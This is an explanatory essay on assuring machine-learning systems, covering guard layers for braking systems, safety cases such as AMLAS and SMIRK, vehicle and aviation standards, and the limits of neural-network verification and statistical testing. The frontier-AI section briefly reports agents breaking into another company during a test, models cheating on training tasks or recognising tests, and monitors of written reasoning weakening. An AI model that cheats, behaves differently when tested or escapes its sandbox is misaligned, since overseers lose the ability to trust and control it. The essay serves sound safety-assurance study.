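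Using two different perception systems helps, but only partly. If each failed once in 10,000 times and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but testing can't establish that the failures are independent, just as it can't for separately written versions of a program. A scene that is hard for one system to interpret is often hard for the other too.

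They have more confidence in layers of guards, which nuclear power stations already use. A control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety limit is crossed. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for the safety claim. The limitation system reduces the number of expensive and disruptive shutdowns.

A car could have a similar middle layer with its own learned perception. Suppose the main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake, which can't identify objects, would stop the car abruptly. The middle layer wouldn't recognise the box either, but it would detect it early enough to change lanes. Because the safety claim depends on the emergency brake, engineers need only modest confidence in the middle layer. The middle layer makes a crude guard less disruptive,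 but it doesn't help the emergency brake detect hazards it would otherwise miss.

To widen that coverage, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several emergency guards, each for a very narrow operational design domain. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras that look further ahead, with images interpreted without machine learning, and slow the car earlier. A separate detector would have to recognise which situation the car is in. They think this task may be simple enough to assure, perhaps even without machine learning. If the detector chose the highway guard in dense traffic, however, the car would have the wrong protection.

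## The view that safety needs a written argument from many kinds of evidence

No method described so far can justify trust in a whole machine on its own. For example, a proof about the brake may depend on test measurements of the camera's error. Safety engineers conclude that someone has to write down how the evidence fits together, in a form that others can challenge.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top claim to evidence through subclaims. When the top claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases from the operators of offshore installations. Safety cases appeal to regulators because the company, which knows its machine best, has to explain why the machine is safe. The regulator can then challenge the weakest step in the explanation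 without needing rules written in advance for that technology.

### A safety case for the camera

The best-known template for learned components is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages. The first sets the top claim, that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. The other five cover requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces its own part of the argument.

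In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a system very similar to the braking example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for country roads, and it exists only in a simulator. Its radar detects an object in the car's path, a neural network uses camera images to classify whether the object is a pedestrian, and if so the car brakes at full force.

They identified two hazards. If the network misses a pedestrian, somebody may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a "ghost", that can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The requirements therefore limit both kinds of error. For any object that the car would hit within four seconds, the network has to meet these limits, among others:

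- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent.
- It misses no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It reports a false pedestrian in no more than 0.1 per cent of images.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian in more than one image.

These limits can serve for the braking example too. At 20 metres a second, a car covers 80 metres in four seconds and needs 40 metres to stop. The top claim is then that the camera network meets the limits on the roads, at the speeds and in the light for which the brake is intended. Five subclaims support it:

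| Stage | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A network within these limits makes the brake safe enough | Hazard analysis, stopping-distance calculations, inspection by other engineers |
| Data | The images represent the operational design domain | Counts of images by distance, light, clothing and direction of walking; checks of the labels |
| Training | The developers chose and trained a suitable network | A log of design decisions, results on the developers' own test images |
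| Verification | The network meets the limits on images that had no influence on its training | Test results on a separate set of images, proofs of local robustness |
| Deployment | The network still meets its requirements inside the car | Simulated and track tests of the whole brake, a log of errors, runtime monitors |

Every method in the earlier sections fits somewhere in the table. Borg and his co-authors relied on testing rather than proof for verification, because they considered testing much more mature for networks like theirs. They also added a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data.

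The subclaim about requirements is probably the hardest to support, because a 7 per cent limit on misses looks far too high beside a target of one fatal accident in 10 million hours. But a single missed image does not cause a crash. At ten images a second, the camera takes 20 images while the car travels from 80 metres away to 40. If the network missed 7 per cent of pedestrians and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person 20 times running about once in 10²³ encounters. If it instead missed certain people every time, for instance because of a dark coat, it would fail to stop for 7 per cent of pedestrians. The safety of the brake depends on where the true rate lies between those figures. The rule about five images in a row helps, but it still allows one sequence in a hundred to be worse.

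A good case also records objections, which engineers call defeaters. For example, a reviewer might point out that hardly any of the images show a person pushing a bicycle, the situation that confused the Uber car in Arizona. To answer this, the engineers could collect new images of people pushing bicycles and test the network on those alone. By the 3/n rule, 43 independent images without a miss would support the 7 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. If the network fails, the engineers have to retrain it, because they can't exclude people with bicycles from a country road.

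Some doubts about simulated images are harder to remove. Borg and colleagues found that these images were a particularly weak source of negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians). A network that never brakes for a simulated traffic cone may still brake for an object the simulator doesn't contain.

AMLAS also assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole car gave the camera the right requirements. If the car can't stop within 80 metres on a wet road, it may hit someone even if the camera meets every requirement. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to address that assumption.

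### Rules written for code

Following older software rules provides much less evidence about a neural network than about conventional software. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for airliner software. It requires engineers to trace code to requirements and back, and to achieve structural coverage. For the most critical software, the tests must run every statement, take every branch, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

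The code that runs a neural network passes these checks easily. The code for the two-neuron network in the worked example is a short loop. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 gives totals of 1 and −1, so a single test runs every line and takes both branches. If somebody replaced the weights with random numbers, the code would stay the same, and one or two tests would almost certainly still cover all of it. Engineers can trace the loop to a requirement to "run the network as supplied", but they cannot trace an individual weight to any requirement. DO-178C can therefore help show that the aircraft computes the network correctly, but not that it is the right network.

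ISO 26262, the established safety standard for cars, has a similar gap because it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A camera network that misses a pedestrian while working as trained has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not cover that hazard.

### What the newer documents require

ISO 21448 is meant to fill that gap by covering hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, engineers first test the system in known hazardous situations. They then look for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system. The standard was still a draft during their project, but ISO published it in full in June 2022.

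ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the two car standards to data collection, model training and monitoring in use, and it requires an assurance argument for the AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and reviews after a few years.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The first edition was published in 2020 and the third in 2023. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics that the case must either cover or justify leaving out. It does not prescribe a technology or a failure rate.

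The European aviation regulator, EASA, has moved more cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its first usable guidance, which covered only Level 1 applications, where the machine assists a human. A second version in March 2024 added Level 2, where human and machine work as a team. Instead of traceable code, EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the data were suitable, that the developers controlled the training, and that the network will perform well on new inputs. The guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal provisions.

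These documents restrict models by job, level of autonomy or method of training, and none sets a maximum number of parameters. AMLAS, for example, focuses on supervised learning that is complete before the system enters service, although Hawkins and colleagues think its advice on requirements and data may also help with reinforcement learning. Under AMLAS, a very large pedestrian detector would require far more work at the verification stage, but with a general-purpose model, engineers would get stuck at the beginning, where they have to define the component's job and its environment.

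### Five claims at 95 per cent

A decision-maker who reads a safety case will want to know how far to believe it. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident in each of the five subclaims about the camera, the top claim needs all of them, and the doubts are independent. The confidence in the whole argument is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77.

A case in which every part looks strong therefore has almost a one in four chance of containing a false subclaim. The engineers would need about 99 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent confidence overall.

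Engineers can add up the doubts without assuming they are independent, so five doubts of 5 per cent leave at least 75 per cent confidence in the whole argument. If all the doubts came from one shared cause, such as a poor simulator, confidence could be as high as 95 per cent.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both calculations on a fragment of a case about whether criminals could use an AI model for cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, far fewer than a complete case would have, yet they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to get 95 per cent for the fragment. They doubt that anyone can be that confident in parts that involve judgements about uncertain future events.

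Engineers can improve the figures by supporting the same claim with separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. Engineers can also claim less. For example, they can be more confident that a brake fails at most once in a million hours than that it never fails.

The claim of at most one failure in a billion hours and the 95 per cent confidence in that claim are two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. For very strict targets, the remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed rate. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the system fails once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is about 50 times the claimed one.

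One way to get the individual figures is the Delphi method, which usually asks a panel of experts for estimates over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts so that other people could repeat the process. That makes the figures easier to reproduce, but the models could also make the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues found precise numbers hard to obtain, but they report that the effort to produce them can improve the case, which is a more convincing benefit than reproducibility.

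### Arguments that convince their own authors

The worst failure of a safety case was probably the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, so she would have them look for ways it could be dangerous.

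Supporters reply that somebody else should do that job. Barrett and colleagues want outside reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, not abolished. The reply is persuasive only if the reviewers are independent. In the SMIRK project, the engineers who formally inspected the requirements all came from participating organisations, though the finished case was published for anyone to criticise.

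Another criticism, which has no good general answer, is that nobody knows when a case is complete. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider it an open question how to decide whether a case has dealt sufficiently with a particular safety concern. The criticism applies equally to proofs and test reports without a written argument, where the gaps would be harder to see.

A more practical objection is that a safety case takes a lot of work. AMLAS prescribes 34 items of documentation, data and evidence, and Borg and colleagues needed all of them for a brake that they say nobody should use in a real vehicle. The brake and its safety case came out of a two-year project. They released everything under an open licence so that other teams could reuse it, which should reduce the work for the next brake but not for a very different system.

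### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The same idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make a similar argument in *Safety Cases*, but note that the methods still need research.

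Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't do the harm in question. A control argument is that the model could do the harm, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do the harm, but can be relied on not to.

Their own example was an inability argument. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the subclaims that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Inability was the natural argument to start with in early 2025. It became much harder to make for the strongest models in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Developers of such models now have to rely mainly on arguments from control and trustworthiness,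 which require evidence about safeguards and the model's behaviour.

OpenAI moved towards this view on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This is weaker than requiring a safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

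The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures. Developers should attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and penalise models that cheat on their training tasks. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it leads to harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice.

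Three days after the statement, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models, which it had paused after a security incident. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company had added safeguards and cut off internet access for the training. On the same day, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Supporters of safety cases want this kind of external challenge, and the findings are also a reason to doubt that a claim of secure containment would have deserved 99 per cent confidence.

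By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not meet its standards. Safety cases may therefore already affect decisions, though for now the company that writes them also decides whether they are good enough.

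If the stages of AMLAS are applied to such a model, several subclaims lack evidence that the camera's case would have:

- **Requirements.** The camera has two hazards and a short list of numerical limits. A general-purpose model has no complete list of what it must not do.
- **Data.** Engineers can compare the camera's images with the roads where the car will drive. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of conditions with which to compare its training data.
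- **Verification.** The camera network behaves the same way in a test as on the road if it receives the same image. A language model may recognise a test, which is why OpenAI wants developers to track this and to set limits that would block a model.
- **Deployment.** The car's guard measures distance. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the reasoning that a model writes down, and the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

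There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and DO-178C match the amount of safety work to the level of risk, whereas developers of frontier AI must decide this for themselves. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI says it wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements.

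OpenAI has since proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves enforcement open. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from the company's internal code, whereas they could measure a car's stopping distance themselves.

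## Does the number of parameters by itself defeat proof?

A proof has to account for every parameter of a network, so a model with a trillion parameters should be harder to assure by proof than by any other method. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) approached language models from the standpoint of verification and cited work on certifying transformers. Zheng and colleagues now call it problematic to extend conventional verification to an entire foundation model, because such models are "large, stochastic, and semantically open-ended". They don't rule such proofs out, and they note that verifiers already handle networks of the size that control and perception need.

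Only the word "large" in that list concerns parameters. Chance is less of an obstacle because a proof could be about the scores that a language model's network computes for each possible next word. Those scores are fixed, and chance enters only when the program picks a word.

Size might still defeat proof if there are too many cases to check, the bounds become too loose to be useful, or the computer runs out of memory. Large models are also transformers, whose operations may be harder to bound than a ReLU.

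### Hard problems in small networks

The theoretical argument against proof rests on a theorem from *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that settles every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

The theorem works by turning a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the puzzle is to find values of true and false that make every clause true. A simple version of the translation goes as follows:

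- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
- Each clause becomes a neuron. For "p or q or not r" it computes ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- One output adds up these neurons, so it counts the false clauses. The formula has a solution if this output can be 0.
- Fractions would spoil the translation, because setting every input to one half makes every clause neuron 0. Two more neurons for each variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A second output adds these up and must also be 0.

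A 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 300 hidden neurons and just under 16,000 parameters, which is about the size of one ACAS Xu network. The variables can be set to true or false in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

We can therefore learn little about large models in particular from the theorem, since hard cases already exist among small ones. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and networks are not normally trained to encode hard logic problems. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas, none with more than 35,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all of them. PyRAT failed on 11 of the 50 formulas that had no solution, although it proved 15 of 18 properties of an image network with 138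 million parameters.

The number of cases a verifier must check depends on how many neurons are undecided, meaning their totals could be either positive or negative. Suppose a neuron receives 3,072 numbers from a small colour image, and its weights are all about 0.02 in size. If each number may change by 1/255, the neuron's total can move by at most about 3,072 × 0.02 ÷ 255 = 0.24. If the total for the original image is 1.5, it stays positive, and the verifier doesn't have to consider both signs. If each number may change by ten times as much, the total can move by 2.4 and the neuron is undecided, even though it still has the same 3,072 weights.

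Larger networks usually have more neurons that could be undecided. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied results that come close to a direct test. He trained an image network called CNN-7 at its standard width and in a wider version, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

| Images and permitted change | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider version |
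|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network made timeouts about twice as common in one case, two thirds more common in another, and no more common in the third. So size matters, but other factors matter more. At standard width, the network trained for changes of 2/255 had five times as many timeouts as the one trained for 8/255, even though a larger change should be harder to verify. This is probably because training for the larger change produced a network that was much easier to bound. That network was also much less accurate.

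### Bounds that widen with depth

If every neuron in a layer has 256 inputs with weights of about 0.05 in size, and each input can vary over a range of width 1, the interval for a neuron's total has width 256 × 0.05 = 12.8. If that interval is centred on zero, ReLU halves it to 6.4. After six such layers, the computed width is 6.4⁶, or about 69,000.

The first of those intervals is correct, but the later ones are far too wide because interval bounds ignore the neurons' shared inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that interval widths grow like ρᵏ, where k is the number of layers and ρ measures the size of the weights, ignoring their signs. In the example, ρ is 12.8 before ReLU halves the width. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the error, while only adding to the number of parameters.

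When they replaced CROWN with intervals for some neurons, the deviation from ordinary CROWN's bounds grew abruptly with depth. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the bounds agreed to within a ten-millionth at two layers, but deviated by 2 to 6 at four layers and by at least 750 at six. Going from two layers to six only about doubles the parameters of such a network. The deviation of 750 comes from using intervals in place of CROWN, so it does not measure the error of CROWN itself.

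CROWN's error is smaller and comes only from the undecided neurons. For a neuron whose total lies between −2 and 2, the line above the ReLU graph is too high by 1 at zero, but for a total between −0.02 and 0.02, it is too high by only 0.01. CROWN needs limits on each neuron's total before it can draw these lines. Loose limits in an early layer produce worse lines, which loosen the limits in the next layer and leave more of its neurons undecided. Depth therefore increases CROWN's error too, though much less than it does with intervals.

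The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" through severe overestimates but work well in practice. Both claims are true of the networks in the competition, but nobody has shown that the methods work well on a network with dozens of layers and a large set of permitted inputs.

### A billion weights on one graphics processor

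A verifier can compute bounds for a network with a billion weights within the memory of one graphics processor. Memory seems the most direct way for size to defeat a verifier, since the standard programs keep all the weights on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 input values and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which makes about 1.07 billion weights. They used CROWN to compute bounds for 2,048 input examples at once, each with a small permitted change. The calculation needed 26.8 gigabytes on one processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two, and each processor had 48 gigabytes.

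The experiment measured memory use and was not meant to prove anything useful about this network, which was also too shallow for the bounds to loosen from layer to layer. Still, the network had about 80,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and the bounds fitted in one processor's memory.

For deeper networks, they borrowed a technique from the training of large models, in which each processor stores a share of the weights and the program assembles one layer at a time as needed. With two processors, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, and the bounds were bit-for-bit identical. More processors would bring diminishing returns, because the tables that CROWN builds are not split among them. In a simplified version of their formula, a network with eight equal layers and two such tables needs 10 units of memory on a single processor, 7 on each of two, and 4 on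 each of eight. The memory needed on each processor can never fall below 3 units.

At four bytes per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would take up about 4.2 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 88 of these processors before any calculation starts. That is expensive, but companies already run such models across many processors.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin think the most important memory problem comes from storing slopes rather than weights. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line at each neuron, and during branch and bound it keeps a separate set of slopes for every case. In one six-layer network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes for 4,096 cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Distributing the weights saved no memory there and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. With 512 cases at a time, the whole calculation needed only 212 megabytes, so an engineer can save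 memory by accepting a longer run. Distributing the slopes as well would help more, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave that to future work.

### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Splitting a ReLU at its bend removes the error. Transformers contain operations whose graphs are curved everywhere, so splitting them reduces the error but never removes it.

The main one is attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different words, or from different patches of an image. For each patch, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one patch by the key of another to get a score. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Three parts of this process cause trouble for a verifier:

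- **Products.** Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The best upper limit on x × y that a verifier can build from flat planes is too high by 1 at x = y = 0. Halving the range of x cuts the worst error to 0.5, and halving it again cuts it to 0.25.
- **Softmax.** Suppose two patches have scores between −1 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately loses that fact and can conclude only that the output lies between 2.4 and 17.6.
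- **Normalisation.** Language models usually rescale the numbers between layers by dividing them by a measure of their spread. If the spread could be anything from 0.1 to 2, the division could multiply a number by anything from 0.5 to 10.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed two small image transformers to the competition, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. To make the models easier to verify, the team limited them to two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). It also replaced the usual normalisation with one that multiplies by fixed numbers after training. The property to be proved was local robustness to changes of at most 1/255 in every colour value, which is one step on the usual scale. α,β-CROWN proved it for 123 of 200 images, with 100 seconds for each.

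Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there are reasons to doubt this result. The contributors had removed images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose an unsound tool. ACT also had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples on other problems.

These transformers, with up to 76,000 parameters, are the largest for which Ladner and colleagues give both a clear size and a proved property. Their overview also lists a vision transformer in a taxiing controller with 203,000 parameters, but that entry looks like a mistake because Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, solved every problem about that controller. Some of the image generators in the competition contain transformers and may be much larger, but the overview gives only one range for all eight generators, from 500,000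 to 68 million parameters.

Ladner and colleagues describe no networks that generate text, but they cite *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*, a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems used networks with only about 4,000 parameters, and without those the share falls to 91 per cent. If parameters were the main difficulty, success should fall as networks grow:

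| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Fully connected image networks | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
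| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, an image network | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The transformers account for 6 per cent of the problems and 37 per cent of those that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. The lattice networks can be almost a thousand times larger, but they have only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem that uses them.

The table can't establish how difficulty grows with network size, because contributors choose their problems. The α,β-CROWN developers left out images that a simple method could already verify, both for the transformers and for the CIFAR-100 networks. The VGG16 result is also weaker than it sounds, because although some of its properties allow changes to every pixel, others allow changes to only one. In another group of problems, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 99 out of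 100. But those problems allowed the camera to move only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotate 0.00025 degrees, and a real robot's camera moves much further. Verifiers can handle large networks partly because engineers use them to check very small sets of inputs.

Verification tools have made progress on ACAS Xu. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, and PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 in the list of results.

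The competition has grown from the seven tools Kaulen and colleagues listed in 2025 to 13 in 2026, when the VGG16 problems also moved from the secondary track to the main one. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. But the VGG16 problems date from 2022 and the transformer problems from 2023, so the largest network in the competition has not grown in four years. The tools have improved on networks of roughly the same size, and the results don't show how well they would do on a network ten times larger.

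### Training a network to be easy to verify

Developers don't have to take a finished network and hope that the bounds are tight. They can compute bounds during training and penalise the network whenever those bounds would permit a wrong answer. This pushes the weights towards values for which even crude bounds are good enough. Kaulen trained his networks in this way, and the cost in accuracy was high:

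| Images and permitted change | Correct on ordinary images | Correct, with a proof for all permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

These are the standard-width networks. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A braking system that recognised only 57 per cent of pedestrians would be unsafe, even with a proof for a third of them.

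This loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical results which imply that, for a robust network, there is a very similar one that can be verified even with interval bounds. But building the similar network probably takes exponential time, so the results don't provide a practical method. How much accuracy a language model would lose is unknown. Its developers would have to compute bounds throughout a very expensive training run, and they would be unlikely to accept a loss like the one on CIFAR-10.

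### Proving only a small part

Zheng and colleagues prefer to prove properties of the parts of a system whose correctness someone can state and check, such as the interface that turns a model's output into a description of the road. Such a proof doesn't get harder as the model behind the interface gets larger.

In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model called Sentence-BERT first turns a sentence into a list of numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot, a question that a chatbot should answer honestly. The contributors reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers, and asked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both settled all 1,080 problems, and in 418 the network was right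 throughout the box.

The proof covers the box and the small network, but not Sentence-BERT, which could turn a new wording of the same question into numbers outside the box. The 662 counterexamples are also limited, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The method avoids the problem of the language model's size by leaving it out of the proof, so engineers have to test that model instead.

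### How much of the difficulty is size

Interval bounds help separate the effect of parameter count from other obstacles to proof. Computing them uses each weight about twice, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. In principle, computing them for a trillion-parameter model would take only a few times as much computation as running it with all its experts active. The calculation would finish and give sound bounds, but they would be worthless because even if the error only doubled at each of 80 layers, the final interval would be about 10²⁴ times too wide.

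If the same trillion parameters sat in one hidden layer behind five inputs, computing the bounds would take a lot of hardware, but depth would not loosen them. The number of parameters mostly determines how much computation the bounds require. Their usefulness depends on the network's depth and operations, and on how many inputs can vary and by how much.

Larger language models usually have more and wider layers, and they accept longer inputs. A prompt of 1,000 words, each represented by 5,000 numbers, gives the model 5 million inputs, more than 30 times as many as VGG16. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right to expect little from direct proofs about whole foundation models for now. But the number of parameters is a poor explanation for the difficulty, because the best verifier fails on more than a third of the problems about transformers with 76,000 parameters or fewer. A language model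 cut down to the size of one ACAS Xu network would still have attention, softmax and normalisation, and a designer who wanted proofs would probably gain more by replacing those than by removing parameters.

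## Do methods that treat the model as a black box escape its size?

The strongest reason to think that black-box methods escape the size problem is that the 3/n rule doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, they support the same claim about a language model as about an ACAS Xu network. Black-box methods also work on models whose parameters are secret. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider black-box statistics the strongest guarantee anyone can obtain for language models in real use, partly because ordinary verifiers don't scale to them. Zheng and colleagues report that a keynote speaker at the expert meeting of March 2026 took a similar view, arguing that foundation models need statistical analysis instead of a proof or a counterexample.

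### The price of a test

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. With 49 billion active parameters, the lower figure for Mistral Large 4, a test with 1,000 tokens takes

2 × 49 billion × 1,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ operations.

| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Tests without a failure | Operations, one ACAS Xu network | Operations, language model |
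|---|---|---|---|
| No more than one failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| No more than one failure in a billion | 3 billion | 8 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²³ |

A model's size determines how much computation each test takes, and the required failure rate determines how many tests are needed. Three billion tests of the small network take less computation than one test of the language model, but a large company could still afford to test the language model. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about five minutes for the 3,000 tests and nine years for the three billion, so a thousand such processors could finish the larger job in three and a half days at full speed. That job processes three trillion tokens, and training a model on them would take roughly three times as much computation.

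Judging the responses is harder. A person who spent a minute on each of three billion responses would need 5,700 years without a break, so testers use an automatic judge, often another language model. If the judge misses one failure in ten at random, n tests with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/(0.9n), slightly higher than the 3/n for a judge that misses none. But if the judge always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

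*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a statistical upper bound on how often a judge is wrong. The bound holds only if the tested model's parameters, decoding method, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same after certification.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing uses samples to support a claim about every input within a certain distance, much as a proof of local robustness does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method puts a simple procedure around an image network:

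1. Add random noise from the bell curve, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the image.
2. Run the network on many noisy copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

If that answer has probability p under the noise, the procedure gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A p of 0.84 gives a distance of σ, and 0.977 gives 2σ. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. After a short move, the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one, so p can't fall below one half until the image has moved by R.

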